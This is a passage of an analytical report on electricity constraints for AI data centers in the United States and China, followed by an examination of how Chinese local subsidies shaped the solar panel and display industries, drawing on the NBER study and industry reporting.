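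Two counts of American data center projects suggest widespread delays. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that the energy analysis firm Currence tracked 777 projects of more than 50 MW. Developers had scheduled about 16 GW to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction by the summer, and construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. Currence expects delays for 30 to 50 percent of the capacity. That estimate looks optimistic, since nearly 70 percent showed no visible progress. NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) counts 12 GW planned for 2026 and finds that nearly half of it faces delays or cancellation. It attributes this to power hardware, above all transformers, which now take up to four or five years to arrive instead of 24 to 30 months.

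Local opposition and shortages of skilled workers are also holding back data centers, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, which cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will come online. Some of that capacity was probably never realistic, because developers often request a connection for the same project in several places to see where they get the best position in the queue. Applicants have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests they have made since 2000, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

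The article argues that the United States has enough energy but takes a long time to connect projects to the grid. The grid operator simulates how a new plant or data center would change power flows at peak demand, works out which lines and transformers need upgrading, and quotes the developer a price. If a project drops out of the queue, the operator may have to repeat the studies for those behind it. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Much of the existing equipment is idle most of the time because operators build for the few hours of highest demand. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024.

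Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. One reason to agree is that AI companies can afford to generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection. When xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of on-site gas turbines. In Mississippi, it has since set up eight generators made from aircraft engines, according to Xinhua. An analyst at the energy research firm Rystad told Xinhua that speed is what counts, whatever the cost or efficiency.

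Huang estimates that each quarter of delay costs a one-gigawatt data center about $10 billion in revenue. If power generated on site cost 10 cents more per kWh than grid power, the data center would pay about $220 million more per quarter, or 2 percent of that revenue. Huang sells the chips and has reason to exaggerate the lost revenue, but even a loss one-fifth as large would far exceed the extra cost of power.

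Money cannot add gas power until the turbines are built. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that gas turbines and gas engines will supply most of the new power over the next two to five years, and finds that the industry has the technical capacity to meet the demand. New nuclear plants and long transmission lines would follow in five to ten years. The use of converted aircraft engines, however, suggests that the supply of ordinary turbines is already tight.

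The growth of the largest sites also supports Epoch's view. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI's Stargate project is further behind. It had 0.3 GW running in April 2026 out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029, although work was under way at six more American sites. Power shortages are slowing the American buildout and making it more expensive, but they have not stopped it. If all 5 GW that Currence found under construction were used for AI on Blackwell chips, it would provide about 5 million H100e, slightly more than China's estimated total at the end of 2026.

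### What one gigawatt produces

When power is scarce, operators get the most from chips that do the most work per watt. The table shows how much computing one gigawatt of IT power supports, using the power figures for Colossus 2, Huawei's CloudMatrix and the building Epoch expects at Horinger in 2028.

| One gigawatt of IT power | Number of chips | Computing power | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
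| Nvidia Blackwell B300 | 465,000 | 1.18 million H100e | 3.7 million TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 625,000 | 480,000 H100e | 2.0 million TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 560,000 | 270,000 H100e | 2.2 million TB/s |

China needs up to four times as much power as the United States to do the same amount of computing. It can supply that much power, but it lacks the chips to use it.

If Morgan Stanley is right that American data centers will still be 33 GW short in 2028, they would have 64 GW. Half of that, if used for AI, could power about 32 million H100e at the efficiency of Colossus 2, which needs about 1 kW per H100e including cooling. To match this with chips of the Ascend 950 generation, China would need about 140 GW, which over a year equals 12 percent of the electricity it generated in 2025. It could probably supply that power within a few years, but it would also need about 65 million chips, more than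 40 times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Huawei's entire 2026 output, by comparison, would use about a quarter of 1 percent of China's electricity.

### When the surplus would matter

The surplus would become an advantage if China had plenty of chips while the United States was still short of power. Chinese companies could then keep installing more servers, while American companies could not, even if they had the money.

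Chinese AI chips are unlikely to be plentiful before 2030. McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse because demand is growing faster than Huawei's output. To make each chip more powerful, Huawei is developing LogicFolding, a design that stacks processor circuits to fit in more transistors without a newer process node. According to Epoch AI, the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Epoch's most optimistic scenario for 2030 has 12 to 18 million H100e, which would need 43 to 65 GW of new IT power at the efficiency of the 950 generation. China's electricity surplus would then be a real help, since few other countries could connect that much power so quickly.

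Transmission lines take so long to build that an American power shortage could last into the 2030s, but companies can soften it by generating power on site or building data centers abroad. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that Gulf states are advertising their energy to attract data centers. Companies can also get more computing from the power they have by installing newer chips. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by about 40 percent a year, which would let an operator double its computing in about two years without using more power.

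Both conditions could hold around 2030, but that would take fast progress in Chinese memory and slow progress on the American grid. The export controls directly affect China's progress because they restrict the equipment it needs to make more memory and better chips.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Since early 2022, China has been trying to use cheap power for computing through a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing. Most of its people and internet companies are in the east, but much of its wind, sun and empty land is in the west. The program designated eight national computing hubs and aimed to move energy-intensive work that can tolerate delays, such as training models or storing data, to western data centers, leaving eastern centers to handle work that needs an instant response.

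*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, describes the price gap behind the plan. Small solar projects in the west sold power for as little as 0.19 yuan per kWh (about 2.7 US cents), while prices in some eastern regions reached 0.43 yuan (6 cents). These are the prices paid to the owners of solar panels. A data center also pays for the grid and for power at night, so it saves less than the gap between these prices.

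Construction went quickly. By 2024 the program had 633 large data centers in operation. But according to The Strategist, some western centers used only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, against a target of more than 60 percent. It gives several reasons:

- Data takes time to travel between west and east, which rules out work that needs an instant response.
- Remote regions lacked the fiber-optic cables to move large volumes of data, so operators had to pay for more transmission capacity, which used up part of the saving on electricity.
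- The centers struggled to find skilled workers and local customers.
- Local governments competed for projects with subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks, and built more than anyone needed. Shaanxi, which is not one of the hubs, built 22 large data centers. Eastern cities such as Shanghai then offered more generous compute vouchers than most western ones, which kept customers in the east.

Guizhou, which officials had promoted as a model for the program, has not made a profit on its data centers. President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI and computing power. Beijing has since told data centers to use at least 60 percent of their capacity and barred new large ones in cities where existing centers use less than 50 percent.

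The distance seems less of an obstacle for chatbots than The Strategist suggests. Light in a fiber cable covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 1,500 km and back. DeepSeek's users wait about 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and hardly anyone would notice 15 more. The delay matters for programs that exchange many messages in a row, such as databases, and the cost of fiber matters for companies that move huge amounts of data. A chatbot sends and receives mostly text, which needs little network capacity.

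Some Chinese data centers sit idle despite the chip shortage, probably because they have the wrong equipment. Facilities for AI and scientific supercomputing make up only 39 percent of China's data center capacity in 2026, according to *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, a Rystad analysis by Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues (2026). The rest are ordinary data centers, which cannot run large models efficiently. According to The Strategist, many of the new centers also use incompatible chip systems, so operators cannot easily combine them for one large job.

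China's AI sites probably have spare capacity. Rystad expects total capacity to reach 40 GW by the end of 2026, which would put the AI and supercomputing share at about 16 GW. The Institute for Progress estimates that there are about 3.5 million H100e inside China, which would need 5 to 9 GW including cooling, depending on their efficiency. Some of the remaining capacity serves scientific computing and older chips, but China still appears to have built more space and power for AI than its chips can use.

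The Strategist interprets the electricity discounts of November 2025 partly as a sign of weak demand, because they also help fill empty data centers. That is plausible for Gansu and Guizhou, two of the three provinces that reportedly offered them, but less so for Inner Mongolia, because companies have been rushing to build there in 2026.

### What 2026 demand has filled

Most of the rush to build AI computing centers is in Ulanqab. In August 2026 the city signed 12 AI computing projects, and five of the planned centers total 6.3 GW, according to *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技. On October 12, nearly 30,000 people were working on 22 construction sites. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus there on August 6 with a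 planned capacity of 2 GW, but does not separate the power already in use from the planned total.

Besides cheap power, Ulanqab has long winters, so operators can cool their machines with outside air for about ten months of the year. It is also two hours from Beijing by high-speed train, so an engineer from Beijing can fix a server there and return the same day. Guizhou and Gansu also have cheap power but no such quick connection to Beijing, which may explain why Ulanqab fills up faster.

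People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips into its own data center in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) adds that DeepSeek wants to use the chips to serve users and has no plans to train models on them. ServerNews, also citing Bloomberg, puts the site in Ulanqab and its planned size at 1 GW. DeepSeek was already advertising for data center engineers in the area in April, which supports these reports.

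The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The 160,000 chips are half the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026, but they would draw only about 290 MW, less than a third of the planned gigawatt. Their peak computing power would be about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has today. DeepSeek appears to have secured far more power than its chips can use.

快科技 values the order of 160,000 chips at more than 40 billion yuan, or at least $36,000 each. The earlier cost comparison used Epoch's assumption of $20,000 for a 950DT. If the higher price is right, the 950DT costs about 50 percent more than Nvidia's H200 for the same memory bandwidth, even with half-price electricity. Huawei may be able to charge so much because buyers have few alternatives.

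Other large domestic clusters are outside the west. Sugon 8000, a supercomputer with 100,000 Chinese chips, started running in the central Chinese city of Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026, evidently without needing the country's cheapest electricity. In another Global Times report, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, Li (2026) says the supercomputer could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens.

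The construction in Ulanqab is evidence that demand for AI data centers has recovered, but not that the empty centers in Guizhou or Gansu are being used. Chinese spending is also still modest. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as their four largest Chinese counterparts.

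### Wasted wind power and the limits of the grid

Ma argues that Beijing now treats computing partly as a way to use up surplus wind and solar power. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030, published in June, treats computing as a source of electricity demand and no longer lists data centers as infrastructure to build. It calls for connecting computing directly to wind and solar farms. The largest data center clusters are in the regions that waste the most renewable power. According to The Strategist, the wasted share in the west still exceeds 30 percent at its worst.

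If the power would otherwise go to waste, a province gives up little by selling it at half price. The subsidy then costs the state less than the discount suggests, and local governments have a reason to offer it that has nothing to do with export controls.

But data centers are not well suited to using surplus power, because solar farms produce their surplus around midday while AI chips run around the clock. Rystad describes a computing base in Ulanqab as one of China's first zero-carbon computing projects. It has 200 MW of wind power, 100 MW of solar power and a battery that can deliver 45 MW for four hours, but on a calm night it still needs the grid, where coal provides much of the steady supply. The hubs must get 80 percent of their power from renewables, but operators can meet the rule largely by buying certificates.

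Operators could also pause their chips when power is scarce, but electricity costs less than 1 percent of what a busy 950DT earns for DeepSeek, so almost no discount would be large enough to justify switching the chip off. Work that can wait is easier to shift to hours when electricity is cheaper, and afternoon prices in Shandong and Sichuan have fallen below zero. But a busy data center has no idle chips in the afternoon to take advantage of those prices.

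Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) describes the first trials of flexible data centers. During an evening peak in August, 11 computing centers in northern Hebei cut their demand by more than 100 MW within about ten minutes. That reduction is less than 2 percent of the power developers plan for the five centers in Ulanqab.

The power draw of AI chips that answer users' questions can change within milliseconds. Chinese grid engineers warn that these swings, combined with variable wind and solar output, threaten the grid's stability. Grid operators can measure a data center's total power use but cannot see what its computers are doing, so they have little warning of the swings.

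Connecting a data center to the grid can also take years in China. In northern Hebei, where data centers already use more than 10 percent of the electricity, a large one waits at least three to five years for a link to a high-voltage substation, according to an engineer at the regional grid company. The wait may be shorter in Inner Mongolia. The median American power plant waits about as long as a large data center in northern Hebei, although waits for power plants and data centers are not directly comparable.

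China's National Energy Administration expects computing centers to use 800 billion kWh in 2030, up from 170 billion in 2025. Rystad, which counts only announced projects, expects 289 billion. Even the official forecast is only about 6 percent of China's expected electricity consumption, while data centers could use nearly 12 percent of US electricity by then. China can generate the electricity for either forecast, but to deliver it to gigawatt sites, its grid companies will have to build substations and lines as fast as developers build data centers.

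## What did subsidies do for China's solar industry?

The provinces that compete for data centers with cheap power and tax breaks are doing much the same as Chinese cities did for solar panels in the 2000s. Within twenty years, China went from having almost no solar industry to making most of the world's panels. How much of this the subsidies caused is harder to say, because demand for panels was growing everywhere. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), attributes 40 to 50 percent of both the industry's growth and the fall in its prices to city government subsidies.

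Factories make solar panels in four steps. Chemical plants purify silicon into polysilicon. Other plants melt the polysilicon, let it harden into blocks called ingots, and saw these into wafers a fraction of a millimeter thick. Cell factories turn each wafer into a cell that converts light into electricity, and module factories wire the cells together behind glass to make the finished panel, called a module.

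### From export factories to a home market

In 2001, when a five-year plan first named solar power as a priority, China had almost no solar panel industry. According to *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm, 2023), scientists who had trained abroad, many at the University of New South Wales in Australia, returned to their hometowns and founded many of the early companies. City governments gave these companies tax breaks, cheap land and cash, partly because officials whose cities grew quickly had better chances of promotion. Wuxi backed Suntech, for example, and Xinyu backed LDK.

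Beijing paid almost nothing for solar power at home, so these companies exported more than 90 percent of their panels. Most went to Europe, where Germany and other countries guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. These European subsidies created much of the demand that allowed the Chinese industry to grow. Panels cost roughly $5 per watt in the mid-2000s, in 2024 dollars. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that Chinese production rose 76 percent a year between 2004 and 2013.

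After the 2008 financial crisis, European governments cut their subsidies, and Beijing stepped in to create a market at home. Its Golden Sun program, begun in 2009, paid up to half the cost of solar projects connected to the grid and up to 70 percent for those off it. In 2011, Beijing set a national guaranteed price for solar power. The home market did not grow noticeably until 2012. Meanwhile, state-owned banks kept lending for new factories, often with guarantees from local governments, although the world already had too many.

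The first collapse came soon afterwards. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* describes how American anti-dumping duties and European trade investigations closed off foreign markets in 2012. Hundreds of Chinese solar companies stopped operating, and Suntech and LDK failed in 2013. By then China had more than half of the world's panel factories, and a panel cost around a dollar per watt.

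Since 2015, Beijing has focused on making the industry more efficient. It lowered the guaranteed price year after year, and its Top Runner program rewarded projects that used the most advanced panels. China still reached its 2020 target for solar installations three years early. By 2019, Chinese companies made 63 percent of the world's panels, and the price had fallen 91 percent since 2004, to about 45 cents per watt.

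The technology also improved. The average cell from a Chinese production line converted 21.8 percent of sunlight into electricity in 2018 and 25.4 percent in 2024, according to CSIS. Chinese teams now set almost half of the world records for cell efficiency, up from none before 2005. In 2024 China produced 93 percent of the world's polysilicon, 97 percent of its wafers, 92 percent of its cells and 86 percent of its modules.

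### Machines from America and Europe

China's solar companies bought American and European machines that had much of the necessary know-how built in, which, as Nahm notes, spared them from developing the core technology themselves. Their contribution was mass production. By 2007 the cells in their mass-produced panels were at least as efficient as those of their competitors, although Chinese laboratories still trailed foreign ones. Chinese machine makers later caught up too. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains* that the world's ten largest suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment are all in China.

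No export restriction seems to have kept Chinese manufacturers from buying foreign machines. The trade barriers that Nahm, CSIS and the IEA discuss limit sales of Chinese panels abroad, not sales of foreign machines to China. The IEA counted one import duty on solar products in 2011 and 16 about a decade later. The machine makers presumably did not want export restrictions, since Chinese factories were among their best customers.

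### Learning by doing

Economists use the term "learning by doing" for the fall in unit cost that comes from accumulated production. Solar manufacturers can cut costs this way without inventing a new kind of panel. Engineers on a running production line learn how thin they can saw a wafer before it breaks and which furnace settings ruin the fewest cells, and these improvements make later panels cheaper.

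Economists usually measure this as the fall in price for each doubling of the total ever produced. Between 2004 and 2019, the world's installed solar capacity grew 173-fold, which is about 7.4 doublings, and the price fell to 9 percent of its starting level:

> 0.09 = (1 − 0.28)^7.4

The price therefore fell by about 28 percent with each doubling. Larger factories, research, cheaper silicon and thinner profit margins also contributed to this decline, and the calculation cannot separate their effects from the effect of learning.

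Learning by doing gives governments a reason to subsidize production. A company that expands early loses money on its mistakes, but competitors can hire its engineers or read its patents to copy what it learned. The company therefore has too little reason to expand, and a subsidy can make up the difference. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found signs of such copying. Solar companies produced more when other solar companies in the same city or province had filed more patents, even after allowing for each company's own patents, workers and equipment.

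They also tested whether production subsidies led to learning. Another researcher had labeled 3,299 Chinese solar patents by hand, and the team used most of them to train a program to distinguish patents for better manufacturing from those for new products or basic science. The program correctly classified more than 90 percent of the patents it had not seen. Cities that subsidized production later filed significantly more manufacturing patents.

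### How the NBER study measured the subsidies

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues read about 2,000 policy documents on solar power and found 78 city subsidies, the first from 2007. Of these, 61 paid for installing panels, 27 for producing them and 12 for innovation, and some covered more than one. Hefei paid 12 percent of the cost of a new production line. Beijing paid 1 yuan per watt for new solar installations, and Guilin gave 10,000 yuan to companies whose research centers earned a provincial certificate. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one subsidy. The team then collected data on the patents, revenue, production capacity and exports of 1,718 panel makers.

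A simple comparison between cities with and without subsidies would be misleading, because cities that already had promising solar companies were probably more likely to subsidize them. The team used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. For the cities that introduced subsidies in a given year, it builds a comparison group out of cities that never did. It gives each of these a weight, chosen so that the weighted average followed the same path as the subsidized cities before the subsidy began. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues call such cities doppelgangers. The effect of the subsidy is then a difference between two changes:

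> Effect = (change in subsidized cities) − (change in their doppelgangers)

If demand from Germany lifts solar companies everywhere, it raises both terms and cancels out.

On average, subsidized cities filed 64 percent more patents than their doppelgangers, or 21.5 a year instead of 13.1. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 140 percent. The table shows how many times larger each outcome was than it would have been without the subsidy, converted using the study's own approximate method.

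| | Any subsidy | Installation | Production | Production and innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Number of solar companies | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Revenue | 2.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 12 |
| Production capacity | 8 | 1.8 | 12 | 19 |

None of the effects of installation subsidies is statistically distinguishable from zero. Residents who are paid to install panels can buy them from factories elsewhere, so their own city's companies gain little, though its air did become cleaner. The last column shows the effects of innovation and production subsidies together, because every city that subsidized innovation also subsidized production.

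The largest multiples make the gains look more impressive than they were because many cities started with hardly any solar production. The average gain in revenue was 371 million yuan (about $55 million) per city per year. The effects grew over time and lasted at least 13 years, but cities that started late gained less, probably because competition had already reduced profits.

Chinese companies file many patents of little value, so the team also counted how often later patents around the world cited them, and found similar results. The growth did not simply come at the expense of neighboring cities. In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that cities next to a subsidized one filed about 45 percent more patents and had higher solar revenue than their own doppelgangers.

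### From cities to the whole country

Comparing cities cannot show the total national effect, because a subsidy in one city may take customers from distant competitors or lower prices for everyone. The team therefore built a model of the industry that covers all 358 cities and treats the rest of the world as an export market. In the model, companies decide whether to enter the industry, whether to pay for innovation and where to sell. The documents rarely allow a consistent measure of a subsidy's size, so the team chose the sizes that best reproduced the effects observed in the cities. These were 16 percent of production costs, 12 percent of innovation costs and, for installation, 8 percent of the price of solar power. They imply total subsidies of 3 billion yuan in 2010, compared with 2 billion in the accounts that companies filed with the government.

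They then ran the model without the subsidies. Revenue and the number of patenting companies still grew to about 3.7 times their 2006 levels by 2020, because demand for energy was rising in China and abroad. With the subsidies, revenue reached about 6 times its 2006 level and the number of patenting companies reached 6.7 times. The price fell by 50 percent with the subsidies and 25 percent without them. They conclude that subsidies explain 45 percent of the increase in innovation, 38 percent of the increase in revenue and half of the fall in price.

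The first two percentages appear to divide the difference by the final level instead of the growth since 2006. Dividing by the growth gives 53 and 46 percent, so the study's claim of 40 to 50 percent is, if anything, slightly low by its own numbers. The price estimate deserves more caution because the price falls by half in the model, while the real price of panels fell by about 90 percent over nearly the same period. The subsidies account for half of the modeled decline, which is much less than half of the actual decline.

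The study also finds that each dollar of subsidy brought China $1.65 in benefits, which is the source of the claim that benefits exceeded costs by 65 percent. Including the damage avoided by burning less coal raises this to $3.24. The $1.65 is the additional revenue of solar manufacturers minus what the coal industry lost. The team uses revenue because most of it pays for Chinese workers and materials. But without the solar industry, those workers and materials would have produced something else, so revenue overstates the gain. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes after 2020, so it leaves out the heavy losses solar companies have made since 2023.

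In the model, spending the same money mainly on innovation would have returned $5.24 per dollar. This result depends heavily on how easily knowledge spreads between companies. When the team halved that spillover, the gain to electricity consumers from the innovation-heavy policy fell from 52 to 27 percent. No city has tried innovation subsidies alone, so there is no direct evidence to check the result against.

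The city comparison is good evidence that production subsidies made local solar industries grow. Matching cities on their earlier growth removes the most obvious bias, but not every bias. A mayor who knew a large company was about to build a factory might have introduced a subsidy for it, and the factory would then be counted as an effect of the subsidy. For the earliest subsidies, the team could match cities on only three years of earlier data.

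The method also cannot measure the effect of support that reached all cities at once, such as the national guaranteed price for solar power or easy credit from state banks. The 40 to 50 percent covers only city subsidies, and Chinese government support as a whole may have had a larger effect. The sample consists of panel makers, so the study provides little evidence about polysilicon, the step where cheap electricity matters most.

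### Cheap coal power and polysilicon

Plants usually make polysilicon by passing a gas containing silicon over electrically heated rods at more than 1,000 degrees Celsius, and pure silicon builds up on the rods. This takes days and a great deal of power. The IEA estimated in 2022 that electricity made up over 40 percent of the cost of producing polysilicon and nearly 20 percent for ingots and wafers. By comparison, electricity makes up about 8 percent of the yearly cost of Huawei's data center at Horinger.

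About 80 percent of the electricity used to make polysilicon worldwide went to plants in Chinese provinces, which paid an average of $75 per megawatt-hour, almost 30 percent less than the world average for industry. That implies a world average of about $107. If electricity at $75 makes up 40 percent of a plant's costs, paying the world average would raise its total costs by about 17 percent. The lower price is a large advantage when every producer sells nearly the same material.

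Polysilicon makers built their plants where electricity was cheap. Xinjiang, in the far west, had 40 percent of the world's polysilicon capacity at the time of the IEA's report. Coal supplied more than three quarters of the electricity in Xinjiang and in Jiangsu, the other main solar province, at prices the government kept favorable. The Breakthrough Institute's *Confronting the Solar Manufacturing Industry's Human Rights Problem* says that the industrial parks and coal mines that attracted the plants to Xinjiang developed under political repression. The United States now stops shipments at the border if it suspects a link to forced labor there.

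Some producers still adjust their output to the price of power. Tongwei, a leading polysilicon maker, raised output from June 2026, when the rainy season brought cheap hydropower to southwestern China, and planned to reconsider in the dry season.

Cheap power helped China take over polysilicon production, but it explains only a small part of the fall in panel prices. Even free electricity would have cut the cost of polysilicon only once, by about 40 percent, while panel prices fell by 91 percent in 15 years. The later steps in making a panel use much less power. The IEA found that making panels in China cost 10 percent less than in India, 20 percent less than in the United States and 35 percent less than in Europe, and attributed the gaps to labor, investment and overhead costs as well as energy. The Breakthrough Institute, which is critical of the industry's record in Xinjiang, also credits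 most of the cost reductions to better technology and manufacturing.

### Overcapacity and the price war

Subsidies built China's solar industry, but they also created far too much capacity. At the end of 2021, the world could make at least twice as many wafers, cells and modules as it needed. Polysilicon, however, was so scarce that its price quadrupled in a year, which made new plants look very profitable. China had also pledged in 2020 to reduce its carbon emissions, and according to CSIS, local governments responded by giving solar companies generous land, tax breaks and loans. Many of the new factories copied existing ones.

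When these factories opened, prices collapsed. A kilogram of polysilicon cost 230 yuan at the start of 2023 and 65 yuan at the end, and the price fell another 40 percent in 2024. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. In July 2026 some modules sold for less than 0.70 yuan (about 10 US cents) per watt, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026). Polysilicon sold for 30 to 32 yuan per kilogram that month, which was below the average cost of production according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026).

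Buyers around the world benefited at the manufacturers' expense. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) reports that 39 countries installed at least a gigawatt of solar power in 2025, six more than the year before. The five largest Chinese manufacturers cut their workforce by more than 30 percent in 2024, and over 40 smaller ones went bankrupt, were bought or left the business. pv magazine puts the losses of Chinese module makers since early 2024 at nearly $5 billion. That is probably too low for the industry as a whole, because IEA's *Recent trends* reports that the ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024 alone.

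The losses have continued this year. In the first nine months of 2026, 19 of the 22 listed Chinese companies that make polysilicon, wafers, cells or modules lost money, according to *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026), a report from the business news outlet Yicai. Together the 22 companies lost 31.4 billion yuan, or about $4.6 billion. LONGi, one of the largest, has lost money for 12 straight quarters, and its debts have grown from 57 to 67 percent of its assets. One smaller company has more debt than assets. Companies that make other equipment for solar farms did much better, and all 99 listed solar companies together nearly broke even.

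Demand at home has also dropped. China installed 111 GW of solar power in the first three quarters of 2026, 54 percent less than in the same period of 2025. Polysilicon plants ran at about 35 percent of capacity in October, according to *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (陆, 2026). Even so, unsold stocks reached 587,000 tonnes, enough for more than six months.

Foreign manufacturers suffered too, although many of them also received subsidies. Norwegian Crystals, a maker of silicon ingots, went bankrupt in 2023. The Swiss company Meyer Burger closed its main German factory in 2024, shifted its focus to the United States and filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Behind high tariffs, the United States has raised its module assembly capacity from 14.5 GW in 2023 to more than 50 GW in early 2025, but it still imports most of the wafers and cells. Even after the price war, China has about 85 percent of the world's capacity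 across the solar supply chain, according to an IEA estimate in a 2026 report covered by pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

Beijing is now trying to close some of the factories that local governments paid for. In December 2025 the leading polysilicon makers and their industry association set up a company with 3 billion yuan in capital to buy and shut down inefficient plants, aiming to remove about a third of capacity. In August 2026 eight polysilicon makers promised not to sell below cost (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). From January 1, 2027, mandatory national standards will limit how much energy plants may use to make polysilicon and wafers, so an industry that moved to Xinjiang for cheap power will have to use less of it.

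There are some signs of recovery. Most of the large companies lost less money in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and some investors expect weak companies to leave faster in early 2027, when many of the loans for the last expansion come due. TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity* still expects the glut to last several more years and says the new standards' effect will depend on how strictly officials enforce them. Local officials may be reluctant to enforce them strictly, since their cities lose jobs and tax revenue when factories close.

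## What did subsidies do for China's display industry?

Displays are a closer parallel to AI chips than solar panels are. A new display factory can cost $7 billion and take three to four years to build. Its machines have to align many thin layers on glass to within a few thousandths of a millimeter. Chinese companies also had to master two kinds of screen, and only a few foreign suppliers made the key machines for the second.

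The older kind of display is the liquid crystal display (LCD), used in most televisions and computers. It has two sheets of glass with liquid crystals between them, and millions of transistors control how much light from a lamp behind the panel passes through each dot. In the newer OLED (organic light-emitting diode) screens, each dot produces its own light. OLED screens are thinner, show deeper blacks and can bend, and most expensive phones now have them.

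### How BOE became the largest LCD maker

China's largest display maker, BOE, began as a state-owned vacuum tube factory in Beijing. Foreign technology made its products obsolete after China opened its economy in 1979. Bloomberg's *Dying Factory Becomes Symbol of China Might in 27-Year Revival* (2019) reports that about 2,600 employees put in 6.5 million yuan of their own money in the early 1990s to keep the company out of bankruptcy.

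In 2003 BOE bought Hydis, the flat-panel business of the South Korean chipmaker Hynix, for $380 million. The purchase gave BOE the technology for its first LCDs. The Beijing city government and the state-owned China Development Bank then brought together nine banks to lend BOE $740 million for a Beijing factory that opened in 2005. The city also lent BOE money itself, converted the loan into shares and later sold them at a large profit.

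That was a fifth-generation factory. Higher generation numbers mean larger glass sheets, which yield more or bigger panels per pass through the machines. China's fifth-generation factories could make panels of up to 26 inches, too small for most new televisions. In September 2008 BOE agreed with the city of Hefei, in eastern China, to build a sixth-generation factory for panels of up to 37 inches. Marbridge Consulting's *BOE to Build 6G TFT-LCD Production Line in Hefei* (2008) names two city-owned investment companies among the partners.

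The financial crisis was spreading, and BOE had made an annual profit only once in four years. But construction of its 17.5 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) factory in Hefei began in 2009, a month after Beijing announced a stimulus package for the electronics industry, according to SHINE's *Ground broken for advanced LCD factory*. China Daily (2009) reports that BOE raised 12 billion yuan from ten investors that June, mainly for Hefei. KrASIA's *Hefei grew its GDP 2,600% in 20 years* reports that BOE chose Hefei partly because the city quickly built a substation for the factory.

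Building in a slump has an advantage for display makers because factories take years to finish. A factory ordered when prices are high often opens during a glut, while one ordered in a slump may open as prices recover. Few companies can build then because their profits and credit are at their weakest, but BOE could because it had the city as an investor.

BOE kept building larger factories. In 2018 it opened the world's first 10.5-generation line, also in Hefei, which cuts six 75-inch panels from each 3.37-by-2.94-meter sheet of glass. That year BOE passed South Korea's LG Display as the largest LCD maker, 15 years after buying Hydis.

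### What the cities paid for

Hefei invested 34 billion yuan ($5.2 billion) in BOE's three factories, according to KrASIA. About 6 billion of that covered a third of the first factory's cost. The later OLED factories followed a similar pattern. The table uses figures from Caixin Global's *Display-Maker BOE Unveils New Plants in Chongqing, Wuhan* (2018) and Wang's *Chinese Display Panel Giant BOE Joins Hands With SOEs* (2023). The local investors' stake in Chengdu is calculated from BOE's investment of nearly 20 billion yuan for 52.6 percent.

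| Planned OLED factory | Total cost | BOE's capital | Local state investors | Remainder, presumably mostly loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chongqing, 2018 | 46.5 billion yuan | 10 billion (22%) | 16 billion (34%) | 20.5 billion (44%) |
| Chengdu, 2023 | 63 billion yuan | 20 billion (32%) | 18 billion (29%) | 25 billion (40%) |

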